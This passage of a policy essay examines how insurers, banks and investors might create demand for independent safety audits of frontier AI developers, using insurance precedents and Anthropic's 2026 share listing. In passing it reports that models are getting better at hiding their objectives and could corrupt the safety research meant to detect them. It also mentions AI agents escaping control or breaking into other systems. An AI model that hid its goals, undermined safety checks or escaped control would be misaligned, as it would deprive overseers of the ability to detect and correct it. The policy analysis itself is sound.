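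These policies could make audits of AI agents common without affecting the companies that train the underlying models. An insurer could change this by charging a business less if it used a model from an audited developer. The business might then press the developer for an audit, though it would have little bargaining power. The discount would have to reflect the losses the insurer pays for, so it would reward audits of data protection much more than audits of catastrophic risk.

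### What frontier developers have

Frontier developers need much larger policies than the specialists sell. OpenAI had obtained up to $300 million of cover for new AI risks through the broker Aon, according to an October 2025 Financial Times report cited by CSIS. That is six times AIUC's maximum but a fifth of the $1.5 billion that Anthropic agreed to pay to settle a copyright case. *Anthropic's IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big* (Sellers, 2026) reports that insurance did not cover all of that settlement. Anthropic also warned prospective investors that a catastrophe could exceed what insurers are able to pay.

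Developers' ordinary business policies probably cover many small accidents. In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, Trout (2025) expects these policies to exclude warlike acts, nuclear and radiological harm, and failures of critical infrastructure. A policy may also cap the payout for a single error, however many people sue. The disasters that most concern safety researchers are therefore largely uninsured.

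Large companies can also insure themselves through a captive, a subsidiary that covers its parent. Google, Microsoft and Meta have used captives for some technology risks, and OpenAI and Anthropic have reportedly considered them. A captive can set money aside for claims, but it is a poor substitute for an outside insurer that might demand an audit, because acting on a strict auditor's findings could mean refusing cover to its own parent.

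Developers' contracts further reduce their need for insurance. OpenAI's standard business terms limit what it owes a customer to the amount the customer paid in the previous 12 months, though it separately protects customers against intellectual property claims. If a business paid $100,000 in that period and loses $10 million because of a faulty model, it may have to bear $9.9 million itself. Such terms do not bind someone who is harmed but never signed the contract.

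Insurers also struggle to learn about the strongest models because developers restrict access to them. The insurance broker Gallagher Re concluded in June 2026 that this leaves insurers to "price uncertainty rather than risk". An auditor with access to unreleased models could help if the developer let it share its findings with the insurer. Under METR's arrangement with Anthropic, the insurer would get only the information available to the public.

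### The argument for compulsory insurance

In *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, the law professor Gabriel Weil proposes requiring frontier developers to carry liability insurance instead of hiring licensed verifiers, who may compete for clients by being lenient. Weil argues that a verifier should lose money when it misjudges a developer.

For insurance to work, developers must be legally responsible for the harm they cause. Otherwise they have little to insure against, and a careless developer costs its insurer no more than a careful one. Weil and Arnold (2025) made this point in *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group* to experts advising California, after the experts' draft had suggested that insurance could work alone.

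Compulsory insurance also makes sense only if legal responsibility is insufficient without it. Weil argues that it is insufficient, mainly because a company cannot lose more than it has. If a company worth $50 billion caused a $500 billion disaster, it would lose no more than if the damage had been $50 billion, so it has little reason to buy insurance for the rest. This applies less to the richest developers. Trout estimated in 2025 that Google's parent company, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon could each survive an unexpected $20 billion bill, roughly the most that private insurers would cover for one company. Trout still favours compulsory insurance because competition, overconfidence and the tendency of safety research to benefit rivals also make developers take too little care.

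The next premise is that insurers will assess developers accurately because mistakes cost them money. An insurer loses money on claims if it charges too little and loses customers if it charges too much. It could hire METR or an accounting firm to audit the developer, but the auditor would answer to the insurer. This is an improvement on letting the developer choose the auditor. A developer could still look for a lenient insurer, but that insurer would be risking its own money.

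Insurers must also be able to set premiums without a long record of accidents. Weil suggests basing them on the computing power used to train a model, the results of safety tests and how widely people use the model. Insurers would charge more where the evidence was unclear. A developer that kept auditors out would therefore pay a higher premium, and letting them in might be the easiest way to reduce it. A major new training run or the publication of a model's weights would trigger a fresh assessment, so the insurer would not rely for long on an outdated audit.

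Finally, governments must find insurers easier to supervise than AI auditors. In Weil's plan, the state would set the minimum amount of insurance and check that insurers could pay, which regulators already know how to do. It would not have to judge whether a model was safe. But the minimum determines which risks the insurer cares about, so the government would still need at least a rough idea of how much damage a model could do.

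If these premises hold, a bad audit would have unusually serious consequences under the plan. The insurer could charge more, demand fixes or refuse cover, and a developer without cover could not operate legally. Illinois, by contrast, does not require a developer to act on its auditor's recommendations. One weakness of the plan is that insurers normally keep their assessments private. Weil would require insurers to disclose their risk assessments and make them liable for false ones.

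### Car insurance and road safety

Weil's main precedent is the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which American car insurers set up in 1959 and still fund. Massachusetts made car insurance compulsory in 1927, and every other state except New Hampshire eventually did the same. The IIHS's crash tests have influenced the design of cars for decades. It also rates how well cars avoid hitting pedestrians. Pedestrians don't choose the car that hits them, so these ratings are a useful parallel for AI that harms people who never used it.

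The tests stay strict because insurers pay when a badly designed car injures someone, and no car maker chooses or pays the tester. AI insurers could set up a similar laboratory together. This would avoid some of the conflicts of interest that arise when developers pay into a common fund, because the insurers funding the laboratory would lose money if its tests were too easy.

Deaths per mile driven in the United States fell by 90 per cent during the twentieth century. Trout credits insurers with part of this, since they paid for crash research and campaigned for compulsory airbags. Roads, medicine, driving laws and car makers' own research also improved, so the overall fall doesn't measure the insurers' contribution.

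The comparison with car insurance is weakest on data. Car insurers see so many crashes that they can check whether highly rated cars injure fewer people. If each of six frontier developers had a 1 per cent yearly chance of a major claim, insurers would see about one every 17 years, so they could not wait for claims to show which safety tests work.

Car insurance covers drivers, while the proposed AI insurance would cover developers. This may help, because a developer that pays the premium can reduce it by changing the model, whereas a driver can only buy a different car and hope that enough others do the same to make the carmaker change its design.

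### Nuclear power

Nuclear insurers cover accidents that are rare but could cause enormous losses. American Nuclear Insurers, a pool of insurance companies, employs nuclear engineers who inspect power plants. Their findings affect each plant's premium, so an operator that neglects its equipment can expect to pay more.

In the 1970s, nuclear insurers estimated that a serious incident would happen about once in every 400 years of a reactor's operation. Trout says this was roughly right, while a government report greatly underestimated the risk at once in 20,000 years. This is good evidence that insurers with money at stake can price a new danger from very little data. But at the insurers' rate, 100 reactors would have a serious incident every four years, while six AI developers would have one only every 67 years, so AI insurers would have even less chance to correct a mistake.

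Serious incidents at American nuclear plants have since become more than ten times rarer. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission also supervises these plants, so insurers are not solely responsible for the improvement. The precedent supports using insurers' inspections alongside a public regulator, but it does not show that insurance could replace one.

Nuclear operators also have a limit on their total liability, set by the Price-Anderson Act of 1957. Each operator buys private insurance, and if an accident costs more than that insurance covers, all the operators contribute to a shared fund. The government backs the scheme. The arrangement made nuclear power insurable, but the limit also gives operators less reason to prevent damage above it. Trout thinks this matters little if the limit is high, because an operator would take most of the same precautions against a $20 billion accident as against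 a larger one.

Reactors are also easier to insure than AI models because their locations are known and an accident starts at one site. A faulty model may cause damage in thousands of businesses, and a stolen one may cause damage years after the theft. The insurer and the policyholder would need to agree in advance which of these losses count as one event, because that affects how much the insurer pays.

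### Why a small policy ignores the worst risks

Whether compulsory insurance leads to good audits depends heavily on how much cover the law requires. With a limit of $100 million, the insurer would pay only 1 per cent of the losses from a $10 billion disaster. Suppose that a developer has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing such a disaster each year and that a thorough audit would halve that chance. The audit would save society an average of $5 million a year, but only $50,000 of that would go to the insurer.

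| Policy limit | Insurer's share of a $10 billion disaster | Insurer's average cost per year | What the insurer saves if an audit halves the risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100 million | 1% | $100,000 | $50,000 |
| $2 billion | 20% | $2 million | $1 million |
| $10 billion or more | 100% | $10 million | $5 million |

If the audit cost $1.5 million, only the insurer with the largest policy would recover the cost from this risk alone. The insurer with the $2 billion policy might still buy it, because the audit would also find smaller problems and because a $2 billion loss could threaten the insurer's survival. The insurer with the $100 million policy might also want an audit, but mainly to find risks of claims up to $100 million. Its auditor could spend months on copyright and data leaks and very little time on biological weapons.

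Weil accepts that insurance would not price the most extreme risks properly, because a disaster could bankrupt the insurer as well as the developer. He argues that insurance would still reduce these risks, because protecting a model's weights, containing the model during tests and monitoring agents help to prevent both ordinary claims and disasters. The Hugging Face break-in supports this argument in the case of AI agents that escape control. The argument is less convincing for biological weapons. A filter that blocks dangerous questions about pathogens does almost nothing to reduce copyright claims, so an insurer with a small policy would have little reason to test the filter.

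### Who would owe what after an accident?

Insurers also need to know what courts will make developers pay for. Eastland (2026) reports in *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* that the Trump administration now favours using legal liability to enforce AI safety, but that this leaves room for disputes over who pays. If a criminal used a business's AI agent, built on a developer's model, to attack a hospital, the hospital might sue the business, the developer or both. An insurer that cannot predict which of them would have to pay will charge more or refuse to sell cover.

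The type of liability also affects whether an insurer wants an audit. Under negligence law, the victim usually has to show that the developer was careless, and an audit report that listed unrepaired faults could help them do so. Trout notes that some cyber insurers have provided lawyers who stopped investigators from sharing their findings with the insured company, to avoid creating evidence of negligence. This protects the company in court but makes it harder to fix the fault. An AI insurer might similarly prefer a vague audit or none.

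Strict liability would remove much of this temptation, because the developer would owe compensation even if it had been careful. The insurer could then save money mainly by preventing accidents. The model law in the Future of Life Institute's *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026) would make frontier developers strictly liable for catastrophes. Workers' compensation, which made American employers responsible for workplace injuries without proof of fault, is an encouraging precedent. Insurers sent inspectors and safety engineers into factories, and injury rates halved between 1926 and 1945, though machinery was improving too.

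### Did cyber insurance improve security?

Cyber insurance is the most discouraging precedent. In 2012 the US Department of Homeland Security gathered experts to discuss how to expand the market, expecting insurers to reward companies for better security. The market grew, but Schwarcz and Wolff conclude in *Why Liability and Insurance Won't Save AI* (2025) that it did little to strengthen security.

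Most cyber insurers relied on long questionnaires instead of technical inspections. A company could truthfully answer that it used multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity at login, and still have old accounts without it. Many insurers based the price mainly on a company's revenue and industry, so companies saved little by improving their security. An AI insurer that priced this way would charge both kinds of developer in the example $3 million whatever the auditor found, and the careful developer would have no financial reason to buy an audit.

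Insurers also lacked good data because companies often did not report attacks and attackers changed their methods. A sudden rise in ransomware claims around 2019 and 2020 surprised insurers, who raised prices sharply. Schwarcz and Wolff expect AI insurers to face the same problems and want governments to directly require audits, tests and reports of harm.

Trout replies that cyber insurers have priced the risk quite well overall. In 2017, despite two famous worldwide attacks, American cyber insurers' claims came to only 32.4 per cent of premiums. The business was therefore profitable, but that does not show that customers became more secure. Trout's better evidence is that some insurers now scan customers' systems continuously, and that they broadly agree on requiring certain protections, including multi-factor authentication.

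Trout also argues that even crude pricing can help. If a developer's premium rises with the number of people using its models, the developer has a reason to expand more slowly. Slower expansion could reduce risk, but this pricing would not create demand for audits, because a careful developer and a careless one of the same size would pay the same premium.

Frontier developers could pay much larger premiums than ordinary cyber customers, which makes serious inspections more likely. By Trout's figures, a typical cyber policy costs between 0.05 and 0.5 per cent of its limit each year. A $5 million policy would bring in $2,500 to $25,000, too little to pay for a thorough inspection. Trout's conversations with insurers suggest that a few hundred million dollars of catastrophe cover for a frontier developer might cost 6 to 10 per cent of the limit. A $300 million policy would bring in $18 million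 to $30 million a year, and a $1.5 million audit would use only 5 to 8 per cent of that. Cyber insurers' shallow checks may therefore reflect small policies as much as any general failing of insurance. The scarcity of specialists would remain a problem.

### Larger policies

The most direct way to address small coverage limits is to require larger ones. Trout compares two possible laws and prefers the one that would apply only to the few leading developers. It would require them to carry at least $2 billion of insurance for named catastrophes, and would forbid both the usual exclusions and the use of captives. Their insurers would also need a strong financial rating, to show that they could pay claims. The other law would make many AI companies buy about $100 million of insurance for all kinds of harm, but would let insurers exclude catastrophes.

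Developers would struggle to find anyone to sell them such policies. Trout expects a few insurers to offer several hundred million dollars of cover at a high price, but the market to fail much above $500 million. If a law required $2 billion of cover and nobody sold it, either developers would have to stop work or the government would have to suspend the rule. Weil accepts that a high premium may force a developer to slow down, because the premium indicates that its work is too risky. That reasoning does not apply when a careful developer cannot buy insurance at any price.

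### Pooling the risk

Developers could insure one another through a mutual, an insurer owned by its customers. In *Bootstrapping Frontier AI Governance by Mutualizing Risk*, Dattani (2026) says such an insurer would enforce standards, review incidents and share safety research. Dattani and both co-authors work for AIUC, which could benefit if AI insurance played a larger role. Nuclear operators already insure some of their risks through a mutual, and many large American law firms have a similar arrangement.

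If six developers in a mutual insurer equally shared a $10 billion loss caused by one of them, each would pay about $1.7 billion. Each would therefore want the others to have strict audits. The mutual could draw on its members' expertise, but it would still need outside auditors to keep competitors from seeing one another's secrets. Members could also agree to lenient audit standards. Their shared liability discourages this, but only for losses they expect to pay.

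A law could create much the same incentive by making every frontier developer pay part of the cost of a catastrophe that any one of them causes. Oxford Law Blogs (2025) suggests that this would lead competitors to monitor one another and perhaps to form a mutual insurer. The law would be least fair to a careful developer with no power to inspect a careless rival, so it should also give developers the right to demand audits of one another.

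If developers could not agree on a mutual, Trout would have the government require insurers to share the risk through a joint underwriting association. This would probably cost developers more and involve less cooperation. But the insurers would choose the auditor, so developers would be less likely to agree on a lenient one.

Investors could also take some of the risk through catastrophe bonds, which AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (2026) recommends for losses too large for ordinary insurance. Buyers of such a bond earn interest but lose some or all of their money if a specified disaster happens, so they would have good reason to ask for an audit before buying. The bond would need to define an AI disaster very clearly.

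### The state as insurer of last resort

No private pool could pay for the largest disasters. The COVID-19 pandemic cost the United States an estimated $16 trillion, 800 times the $20 billion that Trout considers the practical limit for one company. CSIS therefore recommends that Congress prepare a layered scheme like the one for nuclear power. AIUC's study with Anthropic and OpenAI researchers suggests about $500 million of private insurance for each developer, then an industry fund in the low tens of billions of dollars, with the government covering losses above that.

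For a $10 billion disaster, the private insurer would pay $500 million, or 5 per cent, and the industry fund would pay the other $9.5 billion. By the earlier calculation, an audit that halved a 1 in 1,000 risk would save the insurer $250,000 a year and the developers a combined $4.75 million a year. The industry fund would therefore have a much stronger reason than the insurer to buy the audit.

Government cover can create moral hazard too. If taxpayers pay for the worst losses and developers pay nothing for the protection, developers have less reason to prevent those losses. The United States has backed terrorism insurance since the attacks of September 2001, and the AIUC study warns that the scheme is in practice a subsidy. A government could charge each developer according to its risk, but it would need the same information as a private insurer. To get that information, it could choose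 an auditor for each developer and cover only developers that give their auditor access to their unreleased models.

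## Anthropic's share listing and the demands of investors

Like insurers, investors lose money when a developer has a serious accident, because its shares fall in value. But they also gain when the developer grows quickly, so they have reason to want both speed and caution. Anthropic's initial public offering in November 2026 offers some evidence of how much investors care about outside safety checks.

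A company that wants to sell shares to the American public must first file a registration statement, usually on Form S-1, with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). Anthropic published its statement on 26 October. On 10 November it proposed to sell 825 million shares at $70 to $78 each (Anthropic, 2026). The final price was $83. The shares opened at $111.50 on 19 November (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic shares jump 34% at open in record Nasdaq debut*) and closed that day at just over $97 (Stan, 2026, *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*). According to CBS News (2026, *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*), the offering raised a record $81.3 billion, more than the $75 billion SpaceX raised in June.

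Five of the six companies that signed the White House accord now trade on the stock market. The exception is OpenAI, which filed for a listing on 8 June, a week after Anthropic's first filing, according to PitchBook (2026). Both filings seem to have been confidential. OpenAI does not appear to have made its filing public since, so investors can't yet compare what the two companies tell them about safety.

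### What Anthropic told investors

*Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026) reports that the risk section of Anthropic's statement runs to 69,800 words, compared with 15,600 in Meta's when it went public. Besides the usual warnings about competition and regulation, Anthropic told investors that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". According to ABC News' *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk* (2026), Anthropic also admitted that its best models could meaningfully help people trying to develop biological or chemical weapons, that its safeguards "are incomplete", and that people have already got around them.

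Anthropic also warned that its models do a growing share of its safety research, so a misaligned model could corrupt the work meant to detect it. Models have become better at hiding their objectives, and Anthropic said its ability to measure how well they are aligned "may decline as a result", according to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*. An investor who takes this seriously has a good reason to want a third party to measure alignment too.

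Anthropic already has some outside review. Its safety framework, the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), describes how the company selects outside reviewers, what access they get and what their reviews contain. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) concludes from the filing that Anthropic will go ahead with embedded evaluators but will not slow down unless the whole industry does. He also thinks Anthropic plays down the danger "quite a lot" in the filing to sound like a normal company.

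Anthropic revised one of its warnings twice in 15 days. The warning concerned the threshold in its safety policy for AI that doubles the pace of progress, which METR had examined in its autumn reviews. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, compared the versions:

| Date of filing | Could Anthropic miss an acceleration? | Had it met the threshold? |
|---|---|---|
| 26 October | It might not notice one until afterwards | No warning that it was close |
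| 2 November | It had already failed to notice one in time | It might do so "imminently" |
| 10 November | As on 2 November | Yes, judging by its overall progress and the models it expected to build |

Zinner found no announcement of the November decision in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page. Investors therefore learned an important fact about safety that the company had not publicized elsewhere. METR's reviews, published between the second and third versions, may have prompted the changes, but so could the SEC's staff, the banks or Anthropic's own lawyers. Investors cannot check the decision, because Anthropic did not disclose which future models it had in mind or how much it expected them to speed up its research.

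### How securities law could create demand

Section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933 lets investors sue if a registration statement misstates a material fact or omits one that readers need to avoid being misled. A fact is material if a reasonable investor would probably consider it important. Investors don't have to prove that anyone meant to deceive them, and the company has very few defences.

If Anthropic's shares fell 30 per cent below the offer price because a statement about model safety turned out to be false, buyers could claim up to about $24 billion (30 per cent of $81.3 billion). An AAL-2 audit that cost $1.5 million would pay for itself if it reduced the chance of such a claim by 1 in 16,000.

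The directors and the banks that sell the shares are also liable, but they can defend themselves by showing that they investigated reasonably and had good grounds to believe the statement. In 1968 a federal court in New York rejected this defence from the directors and banks of a company that built bowling alleys, because they had relied too heavily on what the company's managers told them. Banks therefore have a reason to want independent evidence.

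An accountant audits a company's annual accounts, and the banks may generally rely on the result unless something looks wrong. But the accountant checks whether the accounts fairly present the company's finances, not whether its models are safe. A dangerous model would matter to the accountant mainly if it affected a figure, such as the money set aside for lawsuits. Some financial figures are also unaudited. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) notes that this was true of Anthropic's third-quarter figures.

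The SEC doesn't confirm the accuracy of a prospectus either. Its staff may question a filing, but the cover of Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) states that no regulator has "passed upon the accuracy or adequacy of this prospectus".

To check statements about safety, the banks usually have to rely on their lawyers, who question managers and read documents. An outside safety audit could check them much better. Suppose a developer called Aspen writes in its registration statement that it tests every model for dangerous abilities before employees use it. The lead bank hires an auditor, who compares Aspen's list of internal models with its test records and finds that two of 14 models went into use untested. Aspen corrects the sentence. Buyers can no longer sue over that claim, and the bank has evidence of a careful investigation if some other statement proves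 false.

A clear advantage of this arrangement over most schemes for frontier audits is that the bank chooses the auditor, and Aspen has to cooperate because it wants the money. But a bank normally earns its fee only if the sale goes ahead. At a fee of 1 per cent, Anthropic's 22 banks would have shared $813 million, but they would have earned nothing if an auditor's doubts had stopped the sale. The banks would also need an auditor without ties to them. Schellman, for example, has a partnership with an investment business of Goldman Sachs, which led the offering with Morgan Stanley.

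The law also covers only what Aspen tells investors. Aspen could comply by admitting that it had not tested two of its models, and it would never have to test them. The Illinois audits have the same weakness.

Investors might never see the auditor's report. Aspen would need the auditor's written consent to quote the report in the registration statement as an expert's opinion, and the auditor would become liable for that part of the statement. A firm earning $1.5 million would hesitate to risk a claim for billions, and a non-profit that charges nothing would have even less reason to take that risk. Auditors would probably prefer to report privately to the bank.

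### Warnings as a cheap substitute

A developer can also reduce its liability by warning investors about risks, which costs far less than an audit. If Anthropic's safeguards fail, investors will struggle to argue that the company misled them, because it told them this might happen.

The federal appeals court that covers California has held that a company can mislead investors by describing a risk as a possibility when it has already happened. This may explain why Anthropic replaced a warning that it might overlook an acceleration with an admission that it had overlooked one. A developer that doesn't know what has already gone wrong can't be sure its warnings are accurate, and an auditor could help it find out.

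Statements of opinion carry a similar risk. In 2015 the Supreme Court held that an honest opinion in a registration statement can still mislead if it leaves out important facts about its basis. A developer could therefore mislead investors by writing that it believes the risk from its models is very low while omitting an outside reviewer's finding that its evidence does not support this. Omitting a private finding would be riskier for the developer than omitting one that investors could read, such as the finding of this kind that METR published about Anthropic's February risk report.

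These pressures are strongest just before a share sale. Investors who sue over later statements under the main anti-fraud rule must usually show that the company knew the statements were false or was reckless about whether they were true. A new public sale would bring back the stricter liability. Anthropic may need such a sale because, Rijo reports, it has committed to spend about $895 billion, nearly all of it on computing and infrastructure.

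### Funding rounds, votes, loans and lawsuits

Investors could also ask for audits directly. There seems to be no public example from 2025 or 2026 of an investor using a funding round, shareholder resolution, loan or lawsuit to demand an independent safety audit of a frontier developer. This is only weak evidence that no investor did so through a funding round or loan, because those terms are often secret. Resolutions and lawsuits are mostly public, so a prominent request made through one would be harder to miss.

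In a private funding round, investors can set conditions before they hand over money. One planning to invest $5 billion could require an AAL-2 audit, which would cost 0.03 per cent of that sum. But a developer with many willing investors can turn away one that asks for too much, and Anthropic had raised $126.8 billion by the time of PitchBook's analysis. PitchBook listed five things investors still needed to know to justify a valuation of $965 billion. These were financial, such as Anthropic's profit margins and the sources of its revenue, which suggests that analysts had more immediate worries than model safety.

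After a listing, shareholders can propose a resolution asking the board to commission an audit. Such votes are usually advisory, and past resolutions about AI at large technology companies mostly asked the company to write a report itself. Anthropic's founders hold a special share with 50.1 per cent of the votes on most matters, so they could defeat a resolution that every other shareholder supported. A vote could still embarrass them, because anyone could calculate the other shareholders' support from the official result. If the founders voted against an audit and the official result was 20 per cent in favour, about 40 per cent of the other votes would have supported it.

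Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust may have more influence than the company's shareholders. The trustees, who are supposed to have no financial interest in the company, can elect a majority of its directors, and those directors could order an audit without worrying about the share price. Mowshowitz doubts they would be so assertive. He notes that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust, and he considers it a good governance body but not an AI safety body.

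Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation, so its directors must balance shareholders' profits against the interests of people the company affects and its stated purpose, the responsible development of AI. Delaware law lets such a company's charter require an outside body to certify regularly how well it pursues its purpose. Investors could ask for a charter amendment that requires a safety audit as this certification, and the requirement would remain when the board changed. They would need the founders' support to amend the charter.

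A lender could require an annual audit and demand early repayment if the developer skipped it. Lenders have more reason to be cautious than shareholders, because they receive the same interest no matter how fast the company grows. But Anthropic doesn't depend much on lenders. Mowshowitz calculates that it had $131 billion on hand before the share sale.

Shareholder lawsuits can force a company to change after an accident, though too late to prevent the first one. After the two 737 MAX crashes, shareholders sued Boeing's directors for having neglected safety beforehand. In the 2021 settlement, the directors' insurers paid the company $237.5 million, and Boeing agreed to add a director with safety expertise and appoint an ombudsperson for its staff. A similar settlement could require a frontier developer to hire an outside auditor. The case also gives directors a reason to read the reports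 they already receive, because ignoring a clear warning makes such a lawsuit easier to win.

### Do investors want caution?

Suppose a developer is about to release a powerful model. If it releases the model now, there is a 95 per cent chance the company will be worth $1.2 trillion, and a 5 per cent chance an accident will make its shares worthless and do $10 trillion of damage to others. If it waits six months to have the model audited and repaired, there will be no accident, but competitors will catch up and the company will be worth only $1 trillion.

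| Who | Average result of releasing now instead of waiting |
|---|---|
| The developer's shareholders | Gain of $140 billion |
| A lender owed $100 billion | Loss of $5 billion |
| A fund that owns 1 per cent of every listed company, if half the damage falls on other listed companies | Loss of $1.1 billion |
| People outside the company | Loss of $500 billion |

Shareholders who own nothing else would prefer to wait before releasing a model only if the chance of an accident were above about 17 per cent. If the damage to everyone else is counted, waiting would be better at any chance above 1.8 per cent. An auditor working for these shareholders could therefore honestly report a 10 per cent chance of an accident, and they could still vote to release the model.

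Investors' behaviour is consistent with this but doesn't prove it. They bought a record amount of Anthropic's shares without a public audit of the whole company's safety. SAN's *Going public puts Anthropic’s safety mission under new pressure* predicts that analysts might judge Anthropic slow and "too safe" if OpenAI released a more powerful chatbot. Mowshowitz reads the filing as a plan to use AI to build better AI, with a warning that Anthropic will lose to its rivals if the plan fails. An audit that slowed that work would threaten the business plan investors had just paid for.

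On the other hand, Anthropic's warnings did not deter investors, nor did its costly dispute with the Pentagon, which began when it refused to allow some military and surveillance uses of its models. Investors may accept some caution if they think it protects the company's reputation. An audit also need not take six months. Evaluators who already work inside the company could do much of it while a model is still in training, which would ease the trade-off between speed and caution.

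The fund in the example is a better source of demand. Many pension and index funds own shares in thousands of companies, including banks, hospitals and power suppliers that a dangerous model could harm. But a fund that owned 5 per cent of the developer and 1 per cent of everything else would gain $4.5 billion on average from the early release. Even a fund that would benefit from an audit has a reason to let another fund demand it, because all of them would share the benefit. Funds could overcome this by demanding audits together. They would still have no financial reason to prevent deaths and other harms that don't reduce the value of listed companies.

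### An audit report as evidence against the company

A developer may fear that investors' lawyers will use an audit report against it. If the auditor described a fault in March and the company told investors in April that all was well, the report would help prove that the company knew about the fault.

Ignorance is a poor defence for misleading statements made to investors before a share sale, but it is more useful for later statements because investors usually have to prove knowledge or recklessness. A developer might therefore welcome an audit before its listing and avoid one the next year.

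The developer could ask its lawyers to commission the audit so that the report might be confidential. This offers limited protection, because a bank or director who wants to use the report to prove a careful investigation will usually have to show it to the other side in a lawsuit. Avoiding an audit doesn't remove the evidence either, since the developer's safety staff also write memos about faults. It is safer to repair the fault and correct what the company tells investors, though a developer in a hurry may not have time.

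### Risks to investors and risks to everyone else

Investors' and the public's interests overlap most on security. A theft of model weights would endanger the public and hurt shareholders, because the weights are the developer's most valuable asset. An audit of how well a developer protects its weights would therefore serve both groups. A check on whether its agents can break into other companies' systems would also serve both, because break-ins bring lawsuits and drive away customers.

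The interests of investors and the public diverge on rare disasters, because shareholders can lose no more than they invested. Auditors working for investors could reasonably stop once they had established that a disaster would bankrupt the company. The public would also want to know how many people the disaster might kill and whether anyone could stop it.

In *Anthropic's IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI's risks to investors*, Chakravorti (2026) argues that AI needs a second prospectus because the first barely covers the risks to everyone else. Anthropic did warn of dangers to humanity in the filing, but the document's purpose was to explain how they might hurt its business. A second prospectus would be more useful if an auditor chosen by neither the company nor its banks had checked it. At a minimum, a developer selling shares could be required to disclose who last audited its safety,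 who chose and paid the auditor, and what it refused to show the auditor.
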